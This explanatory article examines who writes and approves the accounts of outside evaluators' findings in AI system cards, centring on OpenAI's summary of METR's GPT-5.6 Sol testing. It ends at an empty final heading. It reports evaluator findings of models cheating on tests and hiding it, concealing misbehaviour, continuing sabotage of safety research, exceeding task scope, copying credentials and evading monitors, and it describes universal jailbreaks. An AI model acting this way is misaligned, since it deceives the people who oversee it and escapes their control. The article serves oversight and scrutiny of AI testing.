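# Who writes and approves the accounts of outside testing in AI system cards

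## What is a system card, and how do outside test findings get into it?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing how the developer tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it built. The developer does most of the testing described in a card. Many cards also have an evaluator section, which reports what organisations outside the company found when they examined the model, usually before release. Readers have reason to give this section extra weight because the findings come from people with no product to sell. But the section is part of the developer's document, and the developer, the evaluator or both may have written it.

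Companies use different names for these documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on how industry uses them, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as publishers of system cards for their main models. Google calls its nearest equivalent a model card, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes". Meta has mostly used "system card" for a set of 22 explanations of how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see.

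The practice of reporting outside tests goes back to early 2023, when a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. The *GPT-4 System Card* described ARC's findings in OpenAI's own words and disclosed that ARC never had access to the version OpenAI released. The ARC team later became a separate organisation, METR, whose *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* still lists the GPT-4 and Claude evaluations as its earliest.

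Businesses read system cards when deciding whether to build on a model. *Blueprints of Trust* describes the account of known weaknesses as perhaps the most useful part for them. People who grade AI companies also read the cards. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models used one as evidence in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores what OpenAI discloses.

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argued that outside testers protect it against blind spots and "self-confirmation", and that publishing their input builds trust. Better safety ratings are another incentive. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit watchdog, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly because of the company's varied work with external testers. But companies still choose whether to include outsiders' findings. OpenAI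 wrote in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it reports such findings in system cards "where possible and relevant".

### The evaluators

Five organisations come up again and again:

- METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It lives mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.
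- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models "covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals".
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests what models can do in cyber attack, chemistry, biology and autonomous work, and tries to break their safeguards.
- SecureBio works on biological risk and built the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the outside benchmarks in the testing of GPT-5.
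- Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well models carry out cyber attacks.

Developers want different things from outside testers. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, describes evaluators who check the company's own tests and reasoning, evaluators who apply their own methods, and specialists who supply expertise the company lacks. The type of work affects what there is to report. METR's time horizon test produces a number, while its review of OpenAI's risk testing for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, produced recommendations. METR (2025) noted that OpenAI's card for the model included OpenAI's own account of which recommendations it had applied and why.

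### From the access agreement to the published card

This section relies heavily on OpenAI's practice because the company has published excerpts from its contracts and answered a detailed survey about this process. Other developers may work differently.

Outside testing starts with an access agreement. The evaluator promises confidentiality, and the developer gives it access to material the public cannot see, such as early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, "Confidential Information" includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work the evaluator produced by using them, so the evaluator's own findings start out confidential. The parties also agree on the scope of the work, which limits the findings a card can report.

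Then the evaluator runs its tests, often in a hurry. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any evaluator had to its o3 model before release was more than two weeks. The survey's next option up was more than three weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version shortly before its public release. That presumably leaves little time to argue over wording.

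Evaluators make decisions during testing that shape what is written later. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model kept exploiting bugs in the tests and using forbidden shortcuts. METR defined this behaviour as cheating and, following its standard method, marked those attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Anyone summarising the result in one line of a system card has to choose which figures and caveats to include.

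Next, the evaluator writes the first full account of the findings, in its own words, and sends it to the developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that such reports state which claim the test was meant to support, exactly which system the evaluator tested, how much effort it allowed, and how it checked for distortions such as a model underperforming on purpose. The playbook has no matching list for the developer who later condenses the report.

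*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors give a company time to fix the problems assessors find before publication and let it request that information be removed from the text. If a developer repairs a safeguard the week after an evaluator breaks it, the system card can truthfully lead with either the break or the repair.

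The developer then drafts the card, and someone on its staff decides whether to include the outside findings, how much space to give them and which caveats to keep. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that its cards sometimes include excerpts from the evaluator's report that both sides have agreed on, and sometimes a developer summary in OpenAI's own words. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into the card. It did not select the survey option for companies that had committed in advance to reprint an independently written report without redactions.

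The wording can shift even within one card. In the detailed section on ARC's work, OpenAI wrote that the versions ARC evaluated were ineffective at replicating themselves, and that ARC would have to test the final version before anyone could judge the released model reliably. In the overview near the front, OpenAI wrote that ARC had concluded that "the current model is probably not yet capable" of replicating itself. OpenAI left out the qualification about versions there, so someone who read only the overview would not know that ARC had not tested the released model.

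The developer publishes the card when it releases the model, and the developer's wording becomes the standard account of the outside testing. Unless the evaluator publishes its own report, the card is the only public account of its findings. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports on OpenAI models, after OpenAI reviewed the texts. The evaluator chooses the wording of such a report, but the developer may be able to require cuts. The report and the card do not always contain the same information, and METR refers readers of its reports to the system cards for additional discussion.

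OpenAI has recently begun to change how outside evaluators work. In November 2026 it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access to internal systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six spent four months at OpenAI examining training and internal use as well as evaluations. An embedded team will see much more than an outside tester with two weeks of access, which makes any short summary of its work harder to write fairly.

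### Two reviews that run in opposite directions

Two checks can take place, and they are easy to confuse because both are called review. In prepublication review, the developer reads the evaluator's report before release and requests or requires changes. In the opposite check, the evaluator reads the developer's summary in the draft card and points out any problems.

OpenAI's contract excerpts require prepublication review, and evaluators have described going through it. METR opens its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on independence, which sets out the terms of its work and where it discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them. After a similar review of its post on gpt-oss, METR removed a reference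 to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

There is little evidence about whether outside evaluators get to check a company's summary of their findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it shares any summary it plans to publish with the evaluator before release. Sharing a summary falls short of asking the evaluator to approve it, and OpenAI did not explain what happens when an evaluator objects.

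A developer's right to review an evaluator's report doesn't imply that the evaluator can review the developer's draft system card, because the two reviews protect different interests. The developer makes access conditional on reviewing the evaluator's text because it wants to keep the secrets it shares from leaking. OpenAI says it also checks for factual accuracy. The evaluator wants the card to describe its work accurately to the public, and since a confidentiality clause doesn't ensure this, it would need a separate promise from the developer. The contract excerpts require the evaluator to submit its publications for written approval but put no corresponding duty on OpenAI. They are only illustrative, so a full contract might include one. Either way, OpenAI's approval of an evaluator's report doesn't show whether the evaluator saw the card.

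### What an approval can mean

If an outside evaluator read the text describing its findings and was satisfied, its sign-off would be a recorded approval of that text. The approval must be recorded because a call in which nobody objected leaves readers nothing to check. Even then, a record that shows only that the evaluator approved is ambiguous.

An evaluator may have only confirmed facts, such as a number, the model version or the name of the test. It may have agreed to be quoted by name in the card, perhaps while thinking the surrounding passage too positive. Or it may have endorsed a conclusion, such as the developer's judgement that the model is safe enough to release. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explicitly rules out endorsement in its acknowledgements, which thank about forty outside testers by name and add that taking part "is not an endorsement" of OpenAI's deployment plans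 or policies.

METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much these meanings can differ. A hypothetical card might say that METR measured a time horizon of 11.3 hours, which confirms that the model is below the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the top level of concern in OpenAI's safety framework. METR could confirm the number, because its standard method produced it, and might well allow OpenAI to print it. METR also shares the conclusion, having written that it did not believe the model met that threshold. But it based that belief on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because it did not trust the 11.3-hour figure, so the word "confirms" would be wrong.

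## Who writes the sections about outside evaluators' findings?

In its recent system cards, OpenAI usually does not say who wrote the sections on outside evaluators' findings. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) together contain 17 such sections, and OpenAI identified the author of only one. That section, on METR's work in the July card, begins with a reference to METR's full report and the sentence "The following is OpenAI's summary of the report."

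The author matters because these sections contain not only scores but also explanations of the scores, judgements about how dangerous the model is, and warnings about how far to trust the tests. If OpenAI reads an evaluator's results and calls a problem minor, readers get the company's opinion of an outside test rather than the evaluator's opinion.

The count includes every section devoted to tests that an outside organisation ran. It excludes tests that OpenAI borrowed from evaluators and ran itself, which are easy to mistake for outside findings. In the July card, for example, OpenAI ran 350 of SecureBio's virology questions on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that model family, and reported a score of 55.5%. That section is not counted, but a later one is, because it gives the result SecureBio got when it ran its own Virology Capabilities Test, 53.5%.

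Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attacks, is a borderline case. In the September card, OpenAI wrote that "we" ran the evaluations "in collaboration with Gray Swan", then wrote in the next sentence that Gray Swan evaluated the model. The count includes Gray Swan, though it is a little unclear who did the testing and even less clear who wrote about it.

The table covers the body of each card, but not the appendices that OpenAI added to the September card for later products. It includes no cards from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's practice is typical.

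| Card | Evaluator | Subject | Author stated | Wording | Evaluator's own report mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | METR | AI self-improvement | OpenAI | Paraphrase | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | SecureBio | Biology | No | Paraphrase | No |
| GPT-5.6 | Irregular | Cyber attack | No | Paraphrase | No |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute (four sections) | Cyber attack, alignment, monitorability, safeguards | No | Paraphrase | No |
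| GPT-5.6 | Apollo Research | Scheming, deliberate underperformance | No | Paraphrase | No |
| GPT-5.6 | Four unnamed organisations | Safeguards | No | Paraphrase | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in content | No | Paraphrase | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute (two sections) | Alignment, monitorability | No | Paraphrase | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | No | Paraphrase | No |
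| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio (two sections) | Biology, safeguards | No | Paraphrase | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Cyber attack | No | Paraphrase | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four unnamed organisations | Safeguards | No | Paraphrase | No |

None of the 17 sections quotes a sentence from an evaluator. The closest is the word "cheating", which OpenAI put in quotation marks in the METR section. The last column records only whether OpenAI mentioned a report in words, so it would not count a report that OpenAI only linked to from an evaluator's name.

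### The forms OpenAI uses

Fourteen of the 17 sections describe a named evaluator's work with no label showing who wrote the description. Calling them developer summaries is an inference, based on the fact that OpenAI publishes the card and the text refers to the evaluator in the third person, as in "SecureBio found". But an evaluator could have written such a sentence about itself, as organisations often do in press releases.

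The SecureBio section in the July card is a good example. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, one without the usual refusals. OpenAI listed SecureBio's scores and reported its overall conclusion that the model could provide "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but had important weaknesses in judgement, communication and decisions involving risk.

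The exact wording of that conclusion matters because, under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.6 was below that level because the model fell short of the thresholds on three tests OpenAI ran. It mentioned external testing as a further input but did not explain how it weighed SecureBio's conclusion. Substantial help to experts sounds close to the Critical definition, unless SecureBio meant help with routine analysis. A reader cannot tell whether SecureBio left this open or someone lost the detail while shortening its report.

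The METR section is the only one labelled as a developer's summary. Partway through it, OpenAI offers its own explanation for the model's cheating, starting with "We believe". Because of the label, even readers who never open METR's report know that "we" means OpenAI, not METR. In an unlabelled section, "we" could mean either the developer or the evaluator.

Two sections, one in each card, report findings from testers whom OpenAI did not name. Both concern red teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. For GPT-5.6, four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see the reasoning of the model that OpenAI uses to block harmful answers, and got live feedback on whether its filters had flagged an attack. OpenAI's only statement about the results was "All findings from this testing were mitigated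 before launch." It didn't say how many weaknesses the organisations found or how serious they were.

The next section of the same card shows how much more OpenAI could have reported. The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without redesign. It found them in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI wrote that it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific attacks, but that the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. This suggests that fixing each reported attack may not remove the underlying weakness. OpenAI reported no opinion from the four private organisations, so readers can't tell whether they thought the same about their own findings or were more confident.

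The corresponding result in the September card sounds better. OpenAI says four private organisations found no jailbreaks that met its criteria. To meet them, an attack had to unlock content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much the attack damaged the model's performance. The result therefore depends on OpenAI's criteria, and the card doesn't give the number of attacks that fell short of them. OpenAI didn't say whether these were the same four organisations as in July.

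Testers may go unnamed for ordinary reasons. A security company may not want to advertise its clients, for instance, or a contract may forbid naming the testers. OpenAI gave no reason in either card. Without names, outsiders cannot ask the testers whether the account matches what they found, look for any report the testers wrote themselves, or judge how good they are at this work.

The table includes no excerpts marked as quotations and no text that OpenAI identified as the evaluator's own writing. The lack of marked quotations is surprising, because OpenAI said in its survey answer that its cards sometimes include agreed excerpts. Either OpenAI used no such excerpts in these two cards, or it printed them unmarked. The wording of some sections makes the second explanation plausible.

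### Signs of more than one writer

The four sections on the UK AI Security Institute in the July card read as if more than one person wrote them. In the first, on cyber attack, OpenAI is clearly the speaker. It refers to "our ongoing partnership" with the Institute and says that "we provided" early access to the model.

The section on monitorability is different. Monitorability is how easily a monitoring system can detect bad behaviour from the model's written reasoning or its actions. The section describes one benchmark as coming from "an OpenAI paper", an odd phrase for someone at OpenAI to use. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI refers to "our recent research". The section also uses the British forms "incentivised", "summarising", "favourable" and "whilst", though the card mostly follows American spelling.

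The section on safeguards refers to OpenAI in the third person throughout, as in "OpenAI remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards" (UK AISI is the Institute). The section immediately before it, about the four private organisations, uses "we" and "our" in nearly every paragraph. Such a switch to the third person is common in text that two organisations have agreed line by line, since neither can call itself "we".

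The clues suggest but don't establish that the Institute's staff drafted much of the monitorability section and that the two sides negotiated the one on safeguards. The monitorability section also uses the American spelling "behavior", and OpenAI used "whilst" several times in the biology sections of its September card, so it evidently has writers who use British English. An editor who merged notes from both organisations could have produced the same mixture.

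Other passages must at least draw on information from the evaluator. OpenAI explained under a chart of Irregular's results in the July card that the number of challenges differed slightly between models because some devices were unavailable during testing. That detail probably came from Irregular, which ran the tests. OpenAI also introduced Irregular with the same sentence in both cards, calling it "a frontier AI security lab", which sounds like Irregular's description of itself. Neither detail shows who wrote the conclusions.

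The most serious ambiguity is in the September card's section on the Institute's alignment tests. The Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not harm real systems. Astra went outside the scope of the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its actions across these tests included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing fake identities to deceive the developers.

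Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are fake, the results are much weaker evidence about how it would behave in the real world. The text makes this point, then adds a sentence beginning "We note that in previous security incidents non-OpenAI models", which says that those models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of scope. Astra might therefore make the same mistake in a real setting.

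It is unclear whether "we" in this sentence means OpenAI or the Institute. Elsewhere in the card it means OpenAI, but this sentence is part of a list of the Institute's key findings, and the next sentence describes follow-up experiments that the Institute is running. The warning not to dismiss the result could come from the Institute, a government evaluator, or OpenAI could be volunteering it while making clear that the earlier incidents involved other companies' models. A statement of authorship at the top of the section would have shown which of them wrote it.

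### Attribution inside a section

Even without a label, a writer can show readers whose opinion they are getting by attributing each judgement. OpenAI does this unevenly.

In a July section on Apollo Research's testing, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in its reasoning that it was undergoing an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It added that a lower figure isn't clearly an improvement, because the model might still know it is being tested but be less open about it. This caveat is important, but OpenAI doesn't attribute it to anyone, so Apollo may have insisted on it or OpenAI may have thought of it.

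In September, OpenAI attributed the equivalent warning to the evaluator. It wrote that "Apollo believes" the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra often recognised the tests as tests and Apollo had little time. Testing lasted three days, and Apollo had only two days of high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Attributing the warning to Apollo makes it far more informative, because readers learn that the evaluator itself does not want its results taken as reassurance.

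The Institute's monitorability section in the September card has a similar statement. OpenAI reported that the Institute had found capabilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but that it had not directly tested whether Astra does so successfully and "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". According to a separate paragraph on limitations, the Institute could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. Such specific limits would make it hard to quote the findings as stronger than the Institute meant.

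The July section on the Institute's alignment tests is less careful where it matters most. The Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage of AI safety research was already under way. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, it considered the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't disclose it to the user. OpenAI closed the section with an overall verdict that included "minor indications of covert sabotage continuation".

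"Minor" reasonably describes a 1% rate, which was the same for GPT-5.5, but it less obviously fits the concealment. The text applies the word to the Institute's results without attributing it to the Institute, so it could be a grade from the Institute's own scale or OpenAI's reading of the numbers.

### Why is METR treated differently?

OpenAI did not explain why it labelled only METR's section. METR had written its own report, which OpenAI could link to, and OpenAI may have wanted to make clear that the text below the link was only a summary. METR may also have asked for the label. Readers of the July card can learn from the label that OpenAI summarises outside reports, but not whether it did so in the seven other sections on named evaluators. The body of the September card has no METR section and no such label.

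Since the GPT-4 card of 2023, which described ARC's work, OpenAI has changed how much outside testing it reports more than how it credits the writing. The July 2026 card has eight sections on five named organisations, most of them with scores and comparisons to earlier models. OpenAI also says more about which version an evaluator tested. In September, for example, it said that Apollo had a "near-final, representative version" of Astra and that SecureBio's capability scores came from a pre-release version. These details help readers judge the tests, but they don't show who wrote the accounts of them.

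### Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, also from July, describes outside testing in general terms near the front. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and thanked external testers for "running assessments of the model and sharing their results with us". It referred readers to the relevant sections for descriptions of each tester's contribution but did not state who wrote them.

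The phrase "sharing their results with us" suggests that evaluators hand over their findings and Anthropic writes them up, but it would also fit evaluators sending finished paragraphs. It is therefore weaker evidence of who wrote the text than OpenAI's label on the METR section, which identifies both the summariser and the source document.

It matters who writes these sections because an outside finding can affect Anthropic's safety decision, and the public learns about that finding from the card. Anthropic lists red teaming and assessments by third parties among the evidence it uses to decide whether a model crosses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, though it says it may skip some of the more laborious investigations for models that are not at the frontier.

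Anthropic credits the UK AI Security Institute with testing in two section headings, one on cyber attack and one on alignment. The headings "Additional external testing" and "External Red Teaming" name no organisation. The executive summary, which is all that many readers will read, is even less clear about who did the testing. Anthropic lists five cyber evaluations of its own "alongside external cyber range testing" from the Institute, which involves simulated attacks on computer networks. It then writes that "Testing shows" Opus 5 to be more capable than Claude Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks but less capable than Claude Mythos 5. Readers can't tell from the summary whether the Institute reached that ranking, supplied part of the evidence for it, or measured something else.

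The card has about three pages on the Institute's alignment tests, but the summary's paragraph on alignment doesn't mention the Institute. That paragraph opens with Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 is its "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit that Anthropic ran.

Anthropic's alignment assessment also has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment", so the company has already included comments on its own text in a system card. The table of contents has no heading for a similar review by the outside evaluators.

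## What changes when a developer puts an evaluator's findings in its own words?

OpenAI's summary of METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol is the easiest to check, because METR published its own account on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI previewed the model. OpenAI kept METR's two main conclusions, that the time horizon result was not a robust measurement and that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D (AI research that runs without people). It left out every figure, METR's remark that the model conceals misbehaviour, and a warning about future models. It added its own explanation of why the model cheated.

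METR's account is roughly 700 words long, not counting a footnote. OpenAI's paragraph has about 190 words, of which nearly 70 give OpenAI's explanation and about 120 cover what METR did and found. OpenAI calls METR's text the "full report", but its title in METR's *Updates*, a dated list of posts, begins with "Summary", so OpenAI was shortening a text that was already short.

Readers could make similar comparisons for earlier models. In December 2024 Apollo Research published a paper on scheming by several models, including OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI briefly summarised the o1 results in the o1 card. In April 2025 METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reported that o3 sometimes cheated on METR's tests. OpenAI also summarised that evaluation in a card.

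### METR's three estimates

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by giving it software tasks that take people different amounts of time, fitting a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon is much shorter for a higher success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%.

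METR usually reports one estimate with a range. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it gave 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave three estimates, one for each way it treated the cheating.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
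| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting the cheating attempts as successes instead of failures raises the estimate about 24-fold. METR wrote that the highest figure is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. This made the interval so wide that its upper end is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

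Developers will probably have to summarise more results like this. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### The two texts claim by claim

| METR's account | OpenAI's summary | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| METR had access to the final model, a version without the usual refusals, and the raw reasoning | Absent | Omission |
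| The result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating | The same, with METR's definition of cheating almost word for word | None |
| METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software | An "unusually high" rate | Compression |
| Two examples of cheating | Absent | Compression |
| Prompts and task wording can affect the cheating rate | Absent | Omission |
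| Three estimates, none of them robust | The result is not robust; no figures | Omission |
| The model would not enable fully automated AI R&D and does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold | Only the part about automated AI R&D | Omission |
| METR's reasons: test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI | Test results and incident reports from OpenAI | Alteration |
| The model cheats and conceals misbehaviour | Only the cheating | Omission |
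| The visible misbehaviour is a good sign about OpenAI's monitoring | Absent | Omission |
| Much less visible misbehaviour in future models could be a bad sign | Absent | Omission |
| No explanation from the model's training | The cheating may come from persistence and better instruction following | Added interpretation |

OpenAI cut favourable material as well as unflattering material. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, since this suggested that it would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as a model seeking power. METR credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring its internal use of the model and sharing information about incidents. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI printed none of this praise and didn't mention that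 METR had tested the final version, which would have made the evaluation more credible.

### The missing figures

METR itself has a low opinion of the figures, which is a good reason to leave them out. Numbers in a system card soon appear elsewhere without their caveats, and these are easy to misunderstand. A news article, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, gave the lowest and highest estimates but described them as how long GPT-5.6 Sol "worked". The model may need far less than 11.3 hours to finish a task that takes a person that long.

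But the gap between the estimates is a finding too. "Not robust" could describe an estimate that is off by 20% or one that changes 24-fold with a single scoring decision. OpenAI could have written that the estimate ran from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted cheating, and that METR trusted neither end. That would have taken one sentence, less than half the space OpenAI gave its own explanation. Omitting the figures was defensible, but readers lost important information because OpenAI gave no idea of how far apart they were.

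Omitting the examples of cheating matters less, though they show that the model did more than take easy shortcuts. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

OpenAI also weakened METR's comparison with other models. METR reported a record among public models tested on one particular set of agent software, which OpenAI described as "unusually high." That wording is accurate and spares readers the detail about the software, but OpenAI could have reported the record just as briefly. It reported records in the SecureBio section of the same card, where it wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol or its version without refusals achieved "the highest scores to date" on several biology tests.

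### The judgement about automated AI research

OpenAI's sentence summarizing METR's finding on automated AI R&D changes the reasons METR gave. METR had relied on test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI wrote that METR "considered other evaluation results and incident-reporting shared by OpenAI" and then gave METR's conclusion.

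OpenAI's sentence cites incident reports instead of the long-term trend. METR uses those reports to support a different point, that the model has some openly undesirable tendencies. Someone reading only OpenAI's sentence would reasonably guess that the incidents were reassuring about the model.

This change is the most likely to mislead, because a reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. It may still have been innocent. METR did look at the incident reports, and OpenAI may have listed everything METR considered before giving the verdict. OpenAI never explicitly wrote that the incidents led METR to its conclusion.

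OpenAI also dropped METR's statement that the model does not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, although the statement favours OpenAI. OpenAI's own claim is stronger. It classified the model as below High, the level under Critical, and METR's account does not address High at all. If OpenAI had kept the reference to Critical, careful readers could have noticed that METR supported only part of the company's classification. Without it, METR's verdict comes at the end of a section that puts the model below High, and readers may assume that METR agreed. This effect may be accidental, as OpenAI may have thought that one conclusion was enough for a short paragraph.

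### Concealment and the warning about future models

METR named two undesirable tendencies, cheating and concealing misbehaviour, but OpenAI mentioned only cheating in its summary. The omission matters because monitors can catch a model that cheats openly much more easily than one that hides its cheating.

Someone who read the whole July card would still learn about concealment. In a section on its internal use of the model, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say an equation had been computed and verified, although the model knew this was false. According to the UK AI Security Institute's section on monitorability, the model often played down or did not disclose its cheating when summarising its work for users, while calling it cheating in its reasoning. OpenAI may have left concealment out of the METR paragraph to avoid repetition, especially as METR's view rested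 partly on incidents OpenAI itself had reported.

Repetition doesn't fully explain the omission, though. METR wrote that in some of the incidents the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. None of the three incidents that OpenAI summarised in its section on internal use involved this. They involved deleting virtual machines that the user had not named, making the false claim about the equation, and copying login credentials without permission. Confidentiality can't be the reason either, since OpenAI had approved METR's post.

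METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. It found this especially plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment and, according to OpenAI's incident reports, tried more often to deceive people or get around restrictions. METR added that ordinary testing before release cannot settle the question, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

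A system card describes one model, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to leave out METR's warning about future models. But readers need that warning to interpret later cards. OpenAI wrote that reducing the model's tendency to go beyond what users intend is a major focus of its research for future models. If a later card reports less of this behaviour, readers of METR's account will know to ask whether the research worked or the model became better at hiding the behaviour.

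### The explanation OpenAI added

OpenAI placed two sentences of its own between METR's finding about cheating and METR's conclusion about AI R&D. OpenAI suggests there that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent, so that the model sometimes keeps trying to complete a task in ways the test doesn't allow.

OpenAI has good reason to offer an explanation, because it trained the model and knows things about the training that METR does not. It also hedged the explanation with "We believe" and "may". The card would be less useful if OpenAI had reported an unusually high rate of cheating without trying to explain it.

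The explanation is weaker than it first appears. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows. Better instruction following should make those rarer, unless the model obeys the instruction to finish the task but neglects the restrictions. OpenAI describes something close to this in its section on internal use, where it attributes misbehaviour to overeagerness and to the model's assumption that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. It omits that detail from the METR section, where "improved instruction following" sounds like a strength.

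OpenAI also overstated its own evidence. It wrote that METR's result broadly agrees with its internal experiments on misalignment. These appear to be the ones in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the beginnings of real coding sessions at the company, and an automated monitor graded the outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5, though the absolute rates were low. OpenAI suspected in the section on those experiments that the effect was "driven in part" by the model's persistence, but in the METR section it described the increases as "mostly driven" by it.

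Nothing in the card justifies changing a suspected partial cause to the main one. The change may be a mistake by someone summarizing a colleague's section from memory. If so, OpenAI's writers can distort the company's own findings when shortening them, even without a motive, and could do the same to an evaluator's findings.

Another result in the July card doesn't fit OpenAI's explanation well. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of autonomous cyber attack, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. If greater persistence were the main cause of cheating, the newer model should have cheated more there too. The Institute used different tasks from METR, so the result doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests the cause is more complicated.

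Readers who trust OpenAI can treat the two sentences as useful context, while more suspicious readers will notice that the sentences directly follow the bad news and make it sound like a side effect of progress. Both readings are reasonable, and OpenAI could have avoided the problem by putting its explanation in a separate paragraph after METR's findings.

### The June and July versions

OpenAI published two cards for GPT-5.6, a preview on 26 June and a fuller one on 9 July. A 22 July copy of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) has word for word the same METR section as the July card, including the label and the paragraph. OpenAI marked some changes with dated notes, such as the results on automated attacks that it added to the July card on 3 August. The METR section has no such note in either card, so the label and wording were most likely there from the start.

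The June preview had no sections on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, so its readers did not have the Institute's finding about undisclosed cheating. This makes the omission of METR's remark more serious in the preview than in the July card. In the 13 days between the two cards, OpenAI added several pages on outside testing but did not change the METR paragraph. It may have seen no need to, because METR's own account had not changed.

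### Nine recommendations or eight?

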